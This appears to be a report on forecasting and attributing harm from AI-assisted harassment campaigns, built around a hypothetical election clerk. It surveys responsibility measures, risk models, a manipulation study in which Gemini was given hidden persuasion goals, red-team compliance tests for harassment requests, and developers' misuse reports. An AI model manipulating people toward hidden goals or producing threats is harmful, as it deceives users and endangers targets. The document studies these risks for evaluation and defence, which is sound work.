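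Shelly Kagan argued in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) that an individual's expected effect is enough to explain what is wrong, without appeal to the set. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy a chicken change nothing, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. A customer who doesn't know whether hers is the decisive purchase should expect to add one chicken on average. Kagan thought cases like Parfit's must work the same way, because if the victim ends up in agony, some of the turns must have made a difference to how he felt.

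The clerk's resignation could follow this pattern. Suppose nobody knows how many hostile messages she can bear, and her limit is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 40,000. Each message has a one in 40,000 chance of being the one that makes her resign. With 20,000 messages, these chances add up to a 50% chance that she resigns.

Julia Nefsky replied in the same year that Kagan had not shown that any single act must make a difference. The boundary between one level of pain and the next may be vague, so a victim could pass from comfort to agony without any one turn of the switch making him feel worse. In that case no turn is decisive, so nobody has even a small chance of having made the decisive one. This objection applies better to the clerk's fear and exhaustion, which may build up gradually, than to her resignation, which happens on a particular day.

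Expected effects also depend on what the sender knows. Someone who threatens the clerk after she has announced her resignation cannot bring it about, so by Kagan's reasoning he has no share in it, though he may still add to her fear. Another sender may know that she has already received far more threats than it would take to make her resign. His threat has no expected effect on whether she resigns, but he is judged more harshly by Parfit's reasoning than by Kagan's, because he joins a group of people who are together forcing her to resign.

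### A number for responsibility

Two computer scientists proposed a way to measure how responsible each contributor is. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of an act for an outcome as

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. An act that is not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

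Suppose a candidate wins a vote 11–0. One voter switching would not have changed the winner unless five others had switched first, making the score 6–5. The number of others who must switch first, k, is therefore 5, and each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that this measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

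In the clerk's case, we again assume that any 100 threats would have been enough to make her resign. With 400 threats, 300 would have to be removed before her resignation depended on any one of the rest. Each sender's responsibility is therefore 1/301. This is small, but under the but-for test no sender would bear any responsibility.

The developer's degree of responsibility depends on which alternative scenarios the analyst allows. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if hers had not. If the analyst allows a scenario in which Suzy does not throw and Billy misses, Suzy's responsibility is 1. If the analyst rules this out because Billy never misses, his throw has to be removed too, and Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. Similarly, if there are ten similar video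 generators, the developer of one has a responsibility of 1 for the video if the analyst allows a scenario in which the video-maker gives up when he cannot use that one. If he would certainly have tried the others, the analyst has to remove all nine, and the developer's responsibility falls to 1/10.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the responsibility a person could expect to have, given what they believed before acting. In their example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows who. After they all shoot, the man with the bullet has a responsibility of 1 for the death and the rest have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. What people should have known may matter more in court. A doctor who never checked whether a drug was safe for a patient cannot fairly claim that its side effects were a surprise. Similarly, a developer would deserve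 more blame for the hundredth campaign against an election clerk than for the first, because by then it should have known how people were using its product.

These measures cover only part of what people usually mean by blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out a person's intentions and the other options they had, though they think moral judgement requires both. A furious stranger and a bored teenager who each sent one threat would therefore get the same score.

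### Why a forecast needs marginal harm

Multiplying the total harm by a developer's degree of responsibility does not give the amount of harm the developer caused. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all". The voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 1.83 in the 11–0 vote and to 6 in the 6–5 vote, although each vote had only one result.

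A forecast has to estimate the marginal harm of one decision, given how everything else would actually respond. The marginal harms of separate decisions don't have to add up to the total harm.

| Case (one outcome in each) | Responsibility of each contributor | Sum of responsibilities | Outcomes prevented by changing one act | Sum over contributors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1.83 | 0 | 0 |
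| 6–5 vote | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Resignation after 400 threats, when 100 would do | 1/301 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Resignation that needed both a video and a popular account to share it | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The sum of the contributors' individual effects is less than the total harm when contributors can replace one another. Removing any one threat would have changed nothing, although together the threats caused the clerk to lose her job. When several contributors are each necessary, the sum exceeds the total. If hardly anyone would have seen the video without a popular account sharing it, removing either the video or the share would have prevented all 400 threats. Adding the two effects gives 800 threats, twice as many as the clerk received.

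Each of these figures is correct for the decision it describes, but adding them together is an error. Even if none of the ten companies with similar generators could prevent any harassment by withdrawing its own product, the ten products together may do harm. To measure the harm they add as a group, an assessor has to compare the present situation with one in which all ten companies block fake videos of real officials. A regulator considering an industry-wide rule needs this joint figure, while a company deciding whether to release its own model needs the individual one, though it could publish both.

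Some methods divide a total so that the parts always add up to it. The best known, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives each contributor the average of what it adds across every possible order in which the contributors could join. Each voter in the 11–0 election is assigned 1/11 of the result, and the video-maker and the popular account are each assigned 200 of the 400 threats. This would be a reasonable way to split a bill for damages, but it would mislead a platform deciding whether to suspend the account before it shared the video, because suspension would have prevented all 400 threats.

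A contributor can also have a large effect on a harm for which others deserve most of the blame. On Hart and Honoré's view, the choices of users who asked Grok for sexualised images came between xAI and each victim. Yet the number of these images on X fell sharply once xAI restricted the feature.

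## Estimating the expected harm

The rare-event model predicts the number of attacks by multiplying N, the number of people reached, by p, the probability that each of them attacks. The same calculation works for threats and other kinds of act. A threat does less damage than a killing, so a developer who wants the total harm multiplies the number of acts of each kind by their severity (the average harm that one such act does) and adds up the results:

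Expected harm = N × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …)

Here p₁ is the probability that one person commits the first kind of act, s₁ is the severity of that act, and so on. The marginal harm is this total with AI minus the total without it.

Risk analysts use a similar structure for other dangers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often a dangerous sequence of events begins by the probability that it runs to the end and by the harm that results. When the harm depends on a crowd, one video gives millions of people a chance to complete the sequence.

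### A campaign with and without AI

Suppose the earlier figures for attacks on the clerk apply to a video that someone edited without AI. Now suppose an AI generator would have made the footage more eye-catching, so that 20% more people saw it, and more convincing, so that each viewer was 10% more likely to attack. All four inputs are assumptions.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 5 million | 6 million |
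| Probability of an attack, per person | 1 in 10 million | 1.1 in 10 million |
| Expected attacks | 0.5 | 0.66 |
| Chance of at least one attack | 39% | 48% |

AI adds 0.16 expected attacks to this campaign. That would hardly change how the police protect the clerk, since they would want to guard her at either level of risk. But if there are 200 such campaigns a year, AI adds 32 attacks to the 100 that would have happened anyway. Because the attacks would happen in different towns and on different dates, none would meet California's single-incident threshold, even if each one killed its target.

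The calculation keeps the number of campaigns at 200. If AI made videos cheap enough to raise that number to 240, and each campaign still reached six million people, there would be 158 attacks, 58 of them added by AI. But the extra campaigns would compete for the same viewers, so the increase would probably be smaller.

### Which assumption matters most

Changing one input at a time shows how far the result of 32 extra attacks depends on each.

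| Input | Value used | Extra attacks if it is ten times smaller | Extra attacks if it is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns per year | 200 | 3.2 | 320 |
| People reached without AI | 5 million | 3.2 | 320 |
| Probability of an attack without AI | 1 in 10 million | 3.2 | 320 |
| Increase in reach from AI | 20% | 12 | 230 |
| Increase in probability from AI | 10% | 21 | 140 |

The estimate is equally sensitive to the first three inputs, but they are not equally uncertain. Platforms count views, so an assessor is unlikely to be wrong about reach by a factor of ten. Nobody has measured the probability that a viewer attacks, and it could plausibly be anywhere from one in a million to one in a billion. Across that range, the number of extra attacks falls from 320 to 0.32, so this probability accounts for most of the uncertainty in the estimate.

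One way to check an assumed probability is to compare the number of attacks it implies with police records. At a probability of one in ten million, 200 campaigns would lead to 100 attacks a year even without AI. If the police knew of only five attacks on the targets of such campaigns, the probability would have to be 20 times smaller, and AI would add 1.6 attacks instead of 32.

Errors of this size also occur in fields with much better data. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* (Plass, Hilderink and colleagues, 2022) describes a comparison in which the same pollution and health data gave estimates of 1,800 to 18,000 deaths from fine-particle pollution in the Nordic countries, depending on which formula researchers used to link exposure to death.

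### Why a trial cannot measure the probability

A trial would have to show people hostile material and count how many of them attacked someone. This would be unethical because, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, researchers cannot justify causing real harm in an experiment. Their study instead measured milder changes in belief and behaviour among 10,101 participants.

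Even a trial without ethical limits would be far too small. In the Poisson model, the chance of seeing no attacks falls to 5% when the expected number is about 3. A researcher who sees no attacks among n people can therefore put a 95% upper bound on p of

3/n

The approximation works well for samples larger than about 30. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting operations without complications, since a perfect record over 100 operations is compatible with a complication rate of 3%.

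Akbulut and colleagues did not look for violence, but even if they had followed all 10,101 participants and found none, the upper bound on the probability that a user commits an attack would be about 3 in 10,000. That would allow for about 30,000 attackers among 100 million users, whereas the probability in the worked example implies ten. Ruling out any probability above one in ten million would require following 30 million participants and finding no attacks.

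Measuring the effect of AI would be even harder. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a trial would need about 16 billion people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 1.1 in ten million. The two groups together would be roughly four times the world's population.

Drug companies have the same problem with rare side effects. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* (Hammad, Davis and Afsar, 2024) gives the example of a drug that 6,000 patients take for six months, or 3,000 patient-years, without a case of liver failure. The upper bound on the rate is then one case per 1,000 patient-years. If liver failure normally occurs once in 100,000 patient-years, the trials have ruled out only rates more than 100 times normal.

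An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. A cautious analyst might put the upper bound of 3 in 10,000 into the formula for the clerk and expect 1,500 attacks on her. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the pessimism grows when analysts combine several bounds. For example, if nobody in a trial commits a shooting, a stabbing or an arson, adding the three bounds gives 9/n, although the correct bound for all three together is still 3/n.

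*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends being "candid" rather than "conservative". The analyst starts with a range of probabilities based on everything already known, such as police records, and updates it with the new data. If the starting estimate is one in ten million, with a wide range around it, 10,101 peaceful participants would lower it by only about 0.1%. The analyst would have learned almost nothing about violence from the trial, and saying so is fairer than reporting a bound of 3 in 10,000.

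Following whole campaigns would be much more informative. If researchers tracked 200 of them and nobody attacked a target, the same rule would give an upper bound of 3/200, or 0.015 attacks per campaign, compared with the 0.5 assumed in the worked example.

An assessor can also split the probability into stages that are easier to observe. In the clerk's case, 400 threats from five million viewers is one threat per 12,500 viewers. If one threat in 800 led to an attack, the overall probability of an attack per viewer would be one in ten million. This leaves out attackers who give no warning, but police files could at least supply a rate of attacks per threat.

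*Quantifying suicide contagion at population scale* uses stages in a similar way. Its model estimates how quickly people start thinking about suicide and how quickly those already thinking about it die by suicide. It estimates that after the actor Robin Williams killed himself in 2014, news of suicides led people already thinking about suicide to kill themselves at three times the previous rate, and led others to start thinking about it at more than a thousand times the previous rate. The researchers used calls to a crisis line to measure the first stage, and threats might serve the same purpose for attacks.

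Developers have better tools for estimating rare behaviour by the model itself. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses a limited set of test queries to forecast risks in deployments up to 1,000 times larger. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that a small test gives a more accurate forecast of their worst failures. Such methods could help developers estimate how often a generator would produce fake footage of an official on request, and so how many campaigns to expect, but not what viewers will do with the footage.

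### Attributable fractions and double counting

Epidemiologists often know the total number of cases better than the chance that any one person falls ill. They then ask what share of the total a particular exposure explains. If everyone is exposed, the attributable fraction is

(RR − 1)/RR

RR is the relative risk, meaning the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If only a proportion P of the population is exposed, the formula becomes

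P(RR − 1)/(P(RR − 1) + 1)

For example, if a quarter of adults smoke and smoking makes lung cancer 11 times as likely, the fraction of lung cancer cases attributable to smoking is 2.5/3.5, or 71%. Plass and colleagues report that tobacco accounted for 73% of the lung cancer burden in the European Union in 2019.

In the worked example, AI multiplies the risk by 1.32 and all 200 campaigns use it, so the attributable fraction is 0.32/1.32, or 24% (32 attacks out of 132). If only half the campaigns used AI, the fraction would be 14% (16 attacks out of 116). A researcher who knew the total from police records could therefore estimate AI's contribution without knowing the tiny probability that a viewer attacks, but would still need an estimate of the relative risk. If Facebook did account for a tenth of anti-refugee violence in Germany and everyone was exposed, the relative risk would be about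 1.11, but that figure is for a whole platform rather than an AI tool.

Fractions for different causes do not add up to 100%, because one case can have several causes. For heart disease in the European Union, the fractions in Plass and colleagues add up to 269%. Poor diet and high blood pressure alone account for 56% each. To combine them, epidemiologists multiply the shares that each cause leaves unexplained:

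Combined fraction = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)(1 − F₃)…

F₁ is the fraction for the first cause, F₂ for the second, and so on. The figures for heart disease give about 97%.

The formula assumes that the causes work independently, which is doubtful for the clerk. Suppose an assessor attributes 24% of attacks to AI-made footage and 50% to the platform's recommendation system. The formula would attribute 62% to the two combined. But the footage reaches most viewers through recommendations, so the two effects overlap. Plass and colleagues describe an extreme case from research on diet. Drinking too little milk does harm only through a lack of calcium, so epidemiologists include only the lack of calcium in the calculation.

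Fractions of this kind compare past harm with what would have happened in an ideal world where nobody smoked or, here, nobody used AI. Plass and colleagues distinguish them from health impact assessments, which forecast the effect of a realistic policy. A developer deciding whether to block fake videos of officials needs such a forecast. If the block stopped only half the AI-made campaigns, it could prevent at most half of the attacks attributed to AI.

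### Copycats and uneven risk

The expected number of attacks does not depend on whether people act independently, but the chance of at least one attack does. Suppose that 180 of the 200 campaigns without AI are harmless. The other 20 take place where many people already believe officials rig elections, and they lead to five attacks each on average. The total is still 100 attacks, but the chance that a randomly chosen campaign leads to any is about 10%, not 39%.

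Uneven risk can also change the total if the videos that spread furthest provoke people most. Suppose half the campaigns reach one million people, each with a 0.2 in ten million chance of attacking, and half reach nine million, each with a 1.8 in ten million chance. The averages are still five million people and one in ten million. Multiplying them gives 0.5 attacks per campaign, but the correct average is 0.82. Using averages can also overstate the harm AI adds. If the extra million people whom AI reaches are casual viewers, a tenth as likely to attack as the rest, AI adds about 0.06 attacks to a campaign instead of 0.16.

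Copycat attacks would increase the total. Towers, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2015), in *Contagion in Mass Killings and School Shootings*, estimated that each mass killing with firearms in the United States leads to at least 0.30 more, and that the raised risk lasts 13 days on average. If attacks on officials spread in the same way, 100 initial attacks would lead to 30 copycat attacks, those 30 would lead to nine more, and so on. The total would be 100/(1 − 0.3), or about 143, and the number that AI adds would rise from 32 to about 46. The chance that a campaign sets off any violence at all would stay the same, because copycat attacks only happen after an initial attack.

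Researchers disagree about whether this contagion exists. According to *When severe violence becomes a script*, Lankford and Tomek used a different definition and model and found no more clustering of mass killings than chance would produce. Fox and colleagues found that shootings led to more news coverage, but that coverage had little detectable short-term effect on shootings. Part of the disagreement may come from the models. Towers and colleagues assumed that the effect of each killing fades along a particular curve, whereas Boyd and Molyneux (2021), in *Assessing the contagiousness of mass shootings with nonparametric Hawkes processes*, used a method that does not fix the curve in advance. An assessor who estimates the probability of an attack from past records should leave out the copycat multiplier, because those records already include any copycat attacks.

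Very rare disasters are also difficult to account for. If one campaign in 1,000 set off a riot that killed 100 people, riots would cause an average of 0.1 deaths per campaign, the same as 0.5 attacks per campaign would cause if one attack in five killed one person. With 200 campaigns a year, such a riot would happen about once every five years, so several years of data might not include one. Murray and colleagues say their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling them separately.

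### Substitutes and benefits

The 32 extra attacks are the combined effect of all AI video generators, and one company's release may add far fewer. If all 200 campaigns used one company's product, but three-quarters of the people behind them would otherwise have used an equally good rival, the product's marginal harm would be eight attacks.

Attackers can also switch targets. Someone who attacks the clerk after seeing the video might otherwise have attacked a judge, in which case the video endangered the clerk without increasing violence overall. To detect this, researchers would have to count attacks on all officials, including those who weren't the subject of a video.

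AI may also prevent some attacks. A chatbot might calm an angry viewer or explain that the footage is fake. If AI still increased the audience by 20% but made each viewer 17% less likely to attack, the two effects would roughly cancel out, and a larger fall would make the marginal harm negative. The estimate should include these benefits because they affect the same attacks. Other benefits, such as cheaper film-making, matter to the release decision but do not make the clerk safer, so a developer should report them separately.

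For some other kinds of misuse, the estimated effect of AI on expected harm has been negative. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) modelled nine types of cyberattack and estimated that the AI of the time increased expected damage in seven of them and reduced it in two, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. The explanation offered was that AI tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also suspect that the reductions are an artefact of the method, because the language models that supplied these estimates often gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than the researchers had used for attacks without it.

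### Adding up threats, fear and death

An assessor needs a common unit to add up the harm from threats and killings. Public health researchers use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or injury. Smoking caused about 200 million DALYs worldwide in 2019.

The table applies this unit to the campaign against the clerk, on the assumption that AI increases messages and threats by 32%, the same as attacks. The severities are also assumptions. The figure for an attack is an average loss of ten healthy years, because some attacks kill and others injure.

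| Kind of act | Number without AI | Number with AI | Healthy life lost per act | Healthy years lost because of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile message | 20,000 | 26,400 | 15 minutes | 0.2 |
| Threat | 400 | 528 | 2 days | 0.7 |
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.66 | 10 years | 1.6 |

AI causes the loss of about 2.5 healthy years per campaign, or 500 over 200 campaigns, and attacks account for nearly two-thirds of that loss. If the probability of an attack were ten times smaller, messages and threats would account for about 85% of the harm. The total would then depend mostly on acts that researchers can count, although they would still have to decide how bad each one is.

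Fixed severities are a simplification, because harm may not grow in proportion to volume. The 128 extra threats could do less harm than the table's estimate if the clerk is already frightened, or more if they make her resign.

The harm from her resignation is hard to measure in years of health. In the earlier example of her unknown limit, 20,000 hostile messages gave a 50% chance that she would resign. The extra messages from AI would raise this to 66%, which over 200 campaigns means 32 more officials leaving their jobs. Some of them would be healthier after leaving, and the loss would fall mainly on voters and the officials' replacements.

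Standards bodies differ on whether such losses belong in a risk assessment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a safety standard, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. ISO 31000 defines it as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which could include keeping election offices staffed. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety standard for advanced AI because it focuses on protecting life and physical integrity. An assessor who follows Guide 51 would probably count the clerk's fear but might leave out her empty post.

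Money is another possible unit, and Murray and colleagues use it for cyberattacks. It measures ransom payments and the cost of police protection better than it measures fear or silence. A developer could publish the expected numbers of threats, resignations, injuries and deaths alongside any combined total, so that readers who think two days is too little for a threat could use their own figure.

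### Risk models for AI misuse

SaferAI, where Murray and several of the other researchers work, has the most developed method for making such estimates. Its researchers choose a few representative scenarios. For each one, they estimate the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step, and the damage from a successful attack. They first make these estimates for attackers who use little or no AI, relying on past cases.

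Experts then estimate how AI would change each number. The researchers tie these estimates to benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing models. They might ask the experts how likely a criminal group is to write a certain kind of malware if a given task is the hardest one its AI can reliably do. The experts give a best guess and a range, discuss their answers and revise them. A computer then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals. The result can support a claim such as a 10% chance of more than $1 billion in damage a year.

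For the clerk, the steps would cover the video-maker's part, making and posting the footage, and the audience formula would cover what happens after that. Using a range for the probability of an attack would change the answer considerably. If one in a million, one in ten million and one in 100 million were equally likely, the average would be 3.7 in ten million. AI would then add an average of 118 attacks a year, compared with 32 using the middle value alone. The most pessimistic value accounts for nine-tenths of that average, so experts would need to examine that value most carefully.

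The cyber project shows how hard the experts' task would be. Nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached took part, and they estimated one of the nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on smaller businesses. They disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. That limit would do little to reduce disagreement about the probability that a viewer attacks, since all the plausible values are close to zero and the largest may be 1,000 times the smallest.

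Murray and colleagues used language models as substitute experts for the other scenarios. On the ransomware scenario, the models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of the quantities they estimated were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was much larger than the models', in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice mistakes by secretly changing three of the 12 probabilities in a model before sending it to a cybersecurity expert. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and he could compare the figures with a long record of real attacks. A reviewer of the clerk's model might notice an implausible audience size but would have little basis for rejecting a probability that was ten times too high.

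Murray and colleagues believe that their method could also cover harmful manipulation, because it involves an actor, a series of steps and harm that researchers can measure. They make no such claim for diffuse risks that build up over time through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. The clerk's case has features of both, because a single actor starts it but the harm comes from a cascade of other people's choices.

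The cyber modelers do not yet recommend using their exact figures to make decisions. They publish the figures so that experts can see where they disagree and compare the predictions with what happens. The prediction in the worked example could be checked in the same way. If attacks were independent, chance alone would usually move a yearly total of 100 up or down by about ten, so a rise to 132 would stand out. But an unusually bitter election could cause the same rise without AI.

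## Testing models before release and tracking harm afterwards

Records of attacks come too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. Before release, the company can test how strongly the model influences people, whether it will help with harassment, and how a simulated crowd responds to what it writes. After release, it can look for misuse in its users' accounts. In the clerk's case, each method would cover some of what happened, but none would connect the making of the video to the 400 threats.

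### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation in nine experiments, which Akbulut and colleagues described in March 2026. The experiments covered every combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 participants in total.

Each participant first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a national policy. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

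- Manipulation: the model had a hidden goal, such as turning the participant against the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Goal only: the model had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions told it not to deceive the participant or make anything up.
- No AI: the participant read cards that mostly favoured one side.

Each conversation had at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the US) to a civic organisation. In the other experiments, they could ask to speak to an adviser, stake a bonus on an investment, or trade it for a trial of a food supplement. The organisations, funds and supplements were all fictional.

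Akbulut and colleagues reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the number of people who had it divided by the number who did not. Among participants who began on the other side of a policy question, 174 changed sides after reading the cards and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. With the goal-only model, 232 changed sides and 276 did not, for odds of 0.84. The odds ratio is 0.84/0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean the model did no better than the cards.

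| Outcome (manipulation / goal only) | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view much more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04* / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79* |
| Signed a petition or asked for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20* / 1.16* | 1.07* / 1.05* |
| Gave up or staked money | 1.25* / 1.25* | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16* / 1.02* |

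*The 95% range includes 1, so the model may have had no effect.

The model influenced people most on finance and least on health, where the goal-only version sometimes did worse than the cards. The health cards looked like customer reviews and were unusually persuasive, so part of the difference may come from the cards rather than the model. Results for participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a developer cannot assume that a result from one country holds in another.

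The researchers also counted how often the model used any of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in the policy conversations. It did so in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when given only a goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's beliefs or behaviour on policy, but a test that only counted manipulative replies would have rated the version instructed to manipulate more than three times worse.

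The counts are uncertain because another language model produced them. It was correct on about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human raters on only 57% of difficult ones.

One of the eight cues, "othering and maligning", is close to demonisation. It means dividing people into groups and attributing bad qualities to the outsiders or unfairly blaming them. Beliefs were more likely to change in conversations where the model did this, whereas appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. This is a reason to study demonising content more closely, but the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. They also did not assign the cues at random, so the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when it was already failing to persuade.

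Participants had little at stake, and King (2026) cautioned in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere. For harm by crowds, the more important limitation is that each participant talked to the model alone. About 39% of people signed the petition after talking to the goal-only model, compared with 34% of those who read the cards. Multiplying that difference by a million people would give about 50,000 extra signatures, but would leave out anything the signers then persuaded their friends to do.

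No condition in the study resembles watching the video of the clerk, either. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, saying they only partly address the manipulation of groups and do not assess AI as a tool for making campaign material. They also tested only text, though King writes that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video, images and agents next.

### Requests for threats and abuse

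Testing whether a model will help with harassment is simpler. Researchers collect harmful requests, send them to the model and count how often it complies. For the clerk's case, they might ask the model for threats against an election official or a speech that describes election workers as less than human. According to King, Google DeepMind runs separate tests for manipulation and for how its models handle subjects such as terrorism.

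A compliance rate does not measure how bad the failures are. *HarmProfile* (2026), a collection of more than 80,000 harmful outputs from leading models, includes harassment that differs sharply between developers' models. DeepSeek's model wrote step-by-step instructions, Grok used openly hostile imagery, and Kimi invented realistic personal details to make its message more coercive. A pass-or-fail score would count each of these as one failure, even though a target might find a message with convincing details about her life far more frightening than a crude insult.

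A developer that tests only single messages may also overestimate how often its model refuses. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) compared single requests with whole conversations and found much more harmful results in the conversations for all three models it tested.

Even an accurate compliance rate is a poor measure of the amount of abuse, because it leaves out how many people ask. A model that complies with 1% of a million requests produces 10,000 abusive messages, while one that complies with 10% of 10,000 requests produces 1,000. Testing Grok on a fixed list of requests could not have shown how many people would ask it for sexualised images.

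Some requests that help a harasser contain no abuse. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that used invented identities to post political content and asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins to several social media platforms. Many legitimate businesses need similar code, so a model that refused every such request would inconvenience them. A test limited to openly hateful requests would not include requests for this kind of code.

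### Simulated crowds

Because researchers cannot ethically start a real harassment wave, they might try to simulate one with AI agents. They would give each agent a personality and political views, connect the agents in an artificial social network, and show some of them a fake video. Each agent would then ignore the video, share it or write to the target. Researchers could repeat the simulation with a less convincing video or a limit on sharing.

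Small errors in the agents' behaviour can become large errors in the size of the crowd. Suppose each person who shares the video leads, on average, r more people to share it. As with copycat attacks, the expected total, starting from one person, is 1/(1 − r) if r is less than 1. If r is 0.45 for real people, the total is about 1.8 people. If the simulated people share twice as readily, r is 0.9 and the total is 10, more than five times too many. If r is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and the video can keep spreading until it runs out of new viewers.

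Akbulut and colleagues found a similar difference on a smaller scale. They also had Gemini talk to participants simulated by another model, which was told how much they knew and how readily they resisted advice. Gemini used manipulative cues in 64.5% of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 22.3% when given only a goal. Both rates are more than double those with real people. The researchers think the real and simulated participants behaved differently in conversation. They could also give Gemini more aggressive instructions because there were no real people to protect, which may explain some of the gap. Each conversation involved only two models, so the results cannot show how inaccurate a simulation of thousands of people would be.

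Rare attacks are also hard to measure in a simulation. If none of 10,000 simulated viewers attacked the clerk, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the chance that a viewer attacks at about 3 in 10,000, which is far too high to help estimate a chance as small as one in ten million. The agents may also be too polite, since developers train most models not to threaten anyone. Simulations are therefore better for comparing designs, such as two limits on sharing, than for estimating how many people would threaten the clerk.

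### What developers report about misuse

After a model is released, its developer can study what people ask it to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It groups them into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Harassment has no area of its own, though some of it could fall under influence operations or surveillance.

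Anthropic also tries to measure how much more harm an attacker did with AI than they would have done without it, by looking at the speed, scale and depth of each operation. It calls this uplift, but the definition is closer to marginal harm. It says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so nobody can use them to estimate how common misuse is or whether it is rising.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a case of harassment in detail. OpenAI banned the account of a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. In October 2025 he had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, the politician who became Japan's prime minister, but the model refused. Later that month he asked it to edit a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal would have counted as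 a success in a test before release, but it only kept OpenAI's model out of the planning and did not stop the campaign.

The campaign seems to have failed for other reasons. The user said platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's social media accounts within days. The videos OpenAI found had at most four views each.

The same user's reports described harassment of Chinese dissidents abroad. One team claimed to have used more than 50 fake accounts against one pro-Taiwan user of X, posting hostile comments and sending terrorist images in private messages. Another claimed to have spread a false obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, and journalists had separately reported that such notices circulated in August 2023. According to some of the reports, targets had become less active or given up.

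Like the use of an AI swarm, this was ordinary misuse. Few people seem to have joined in. Of more than 50,000 posts that one unit made on Western platforms, fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. But 50 hostile accounts can frighten a person even if nobody else reads the posts.

OpenAI also had a rare chance to compare posts that a Russian operation had generated together from one prompt. There were seven posts, and six of them appeared on X. One, from an account with over 600,000 followers, got more than 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, got 57. OpenAI concluded that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. This is only one batch, but it supports the view that testing a message cannot show how many people it will reach.

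### Grading operations by how far they spread

OpenAI grades some covert influence operations with a scale from Ben Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which the Brookings Institution published in 2020. The scale is for researchers who find an operation but do not know what its operators wanted. It grades where the material spread and who repeated it, because researchers can observe these without having to measure changes in opinion.

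| Category | What happens | When the video of the clerk would qualify |
|---|---|---|
| One | The material stays in one community on one platform | Only one forum of people who distrust elections sees it |
| Two | It reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Its five million viewers have varied interests but use the same platform |
| Three | It reaches several communities on several platforms | People copy it to other platforms, where new audiences see it |
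| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | Television news repeats the accusation |
| Five | Celebrities, candidates or other prominent people amplify it | A candidate for governor shares it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence | The county closes the election office, or the video tells viewers to attack her |

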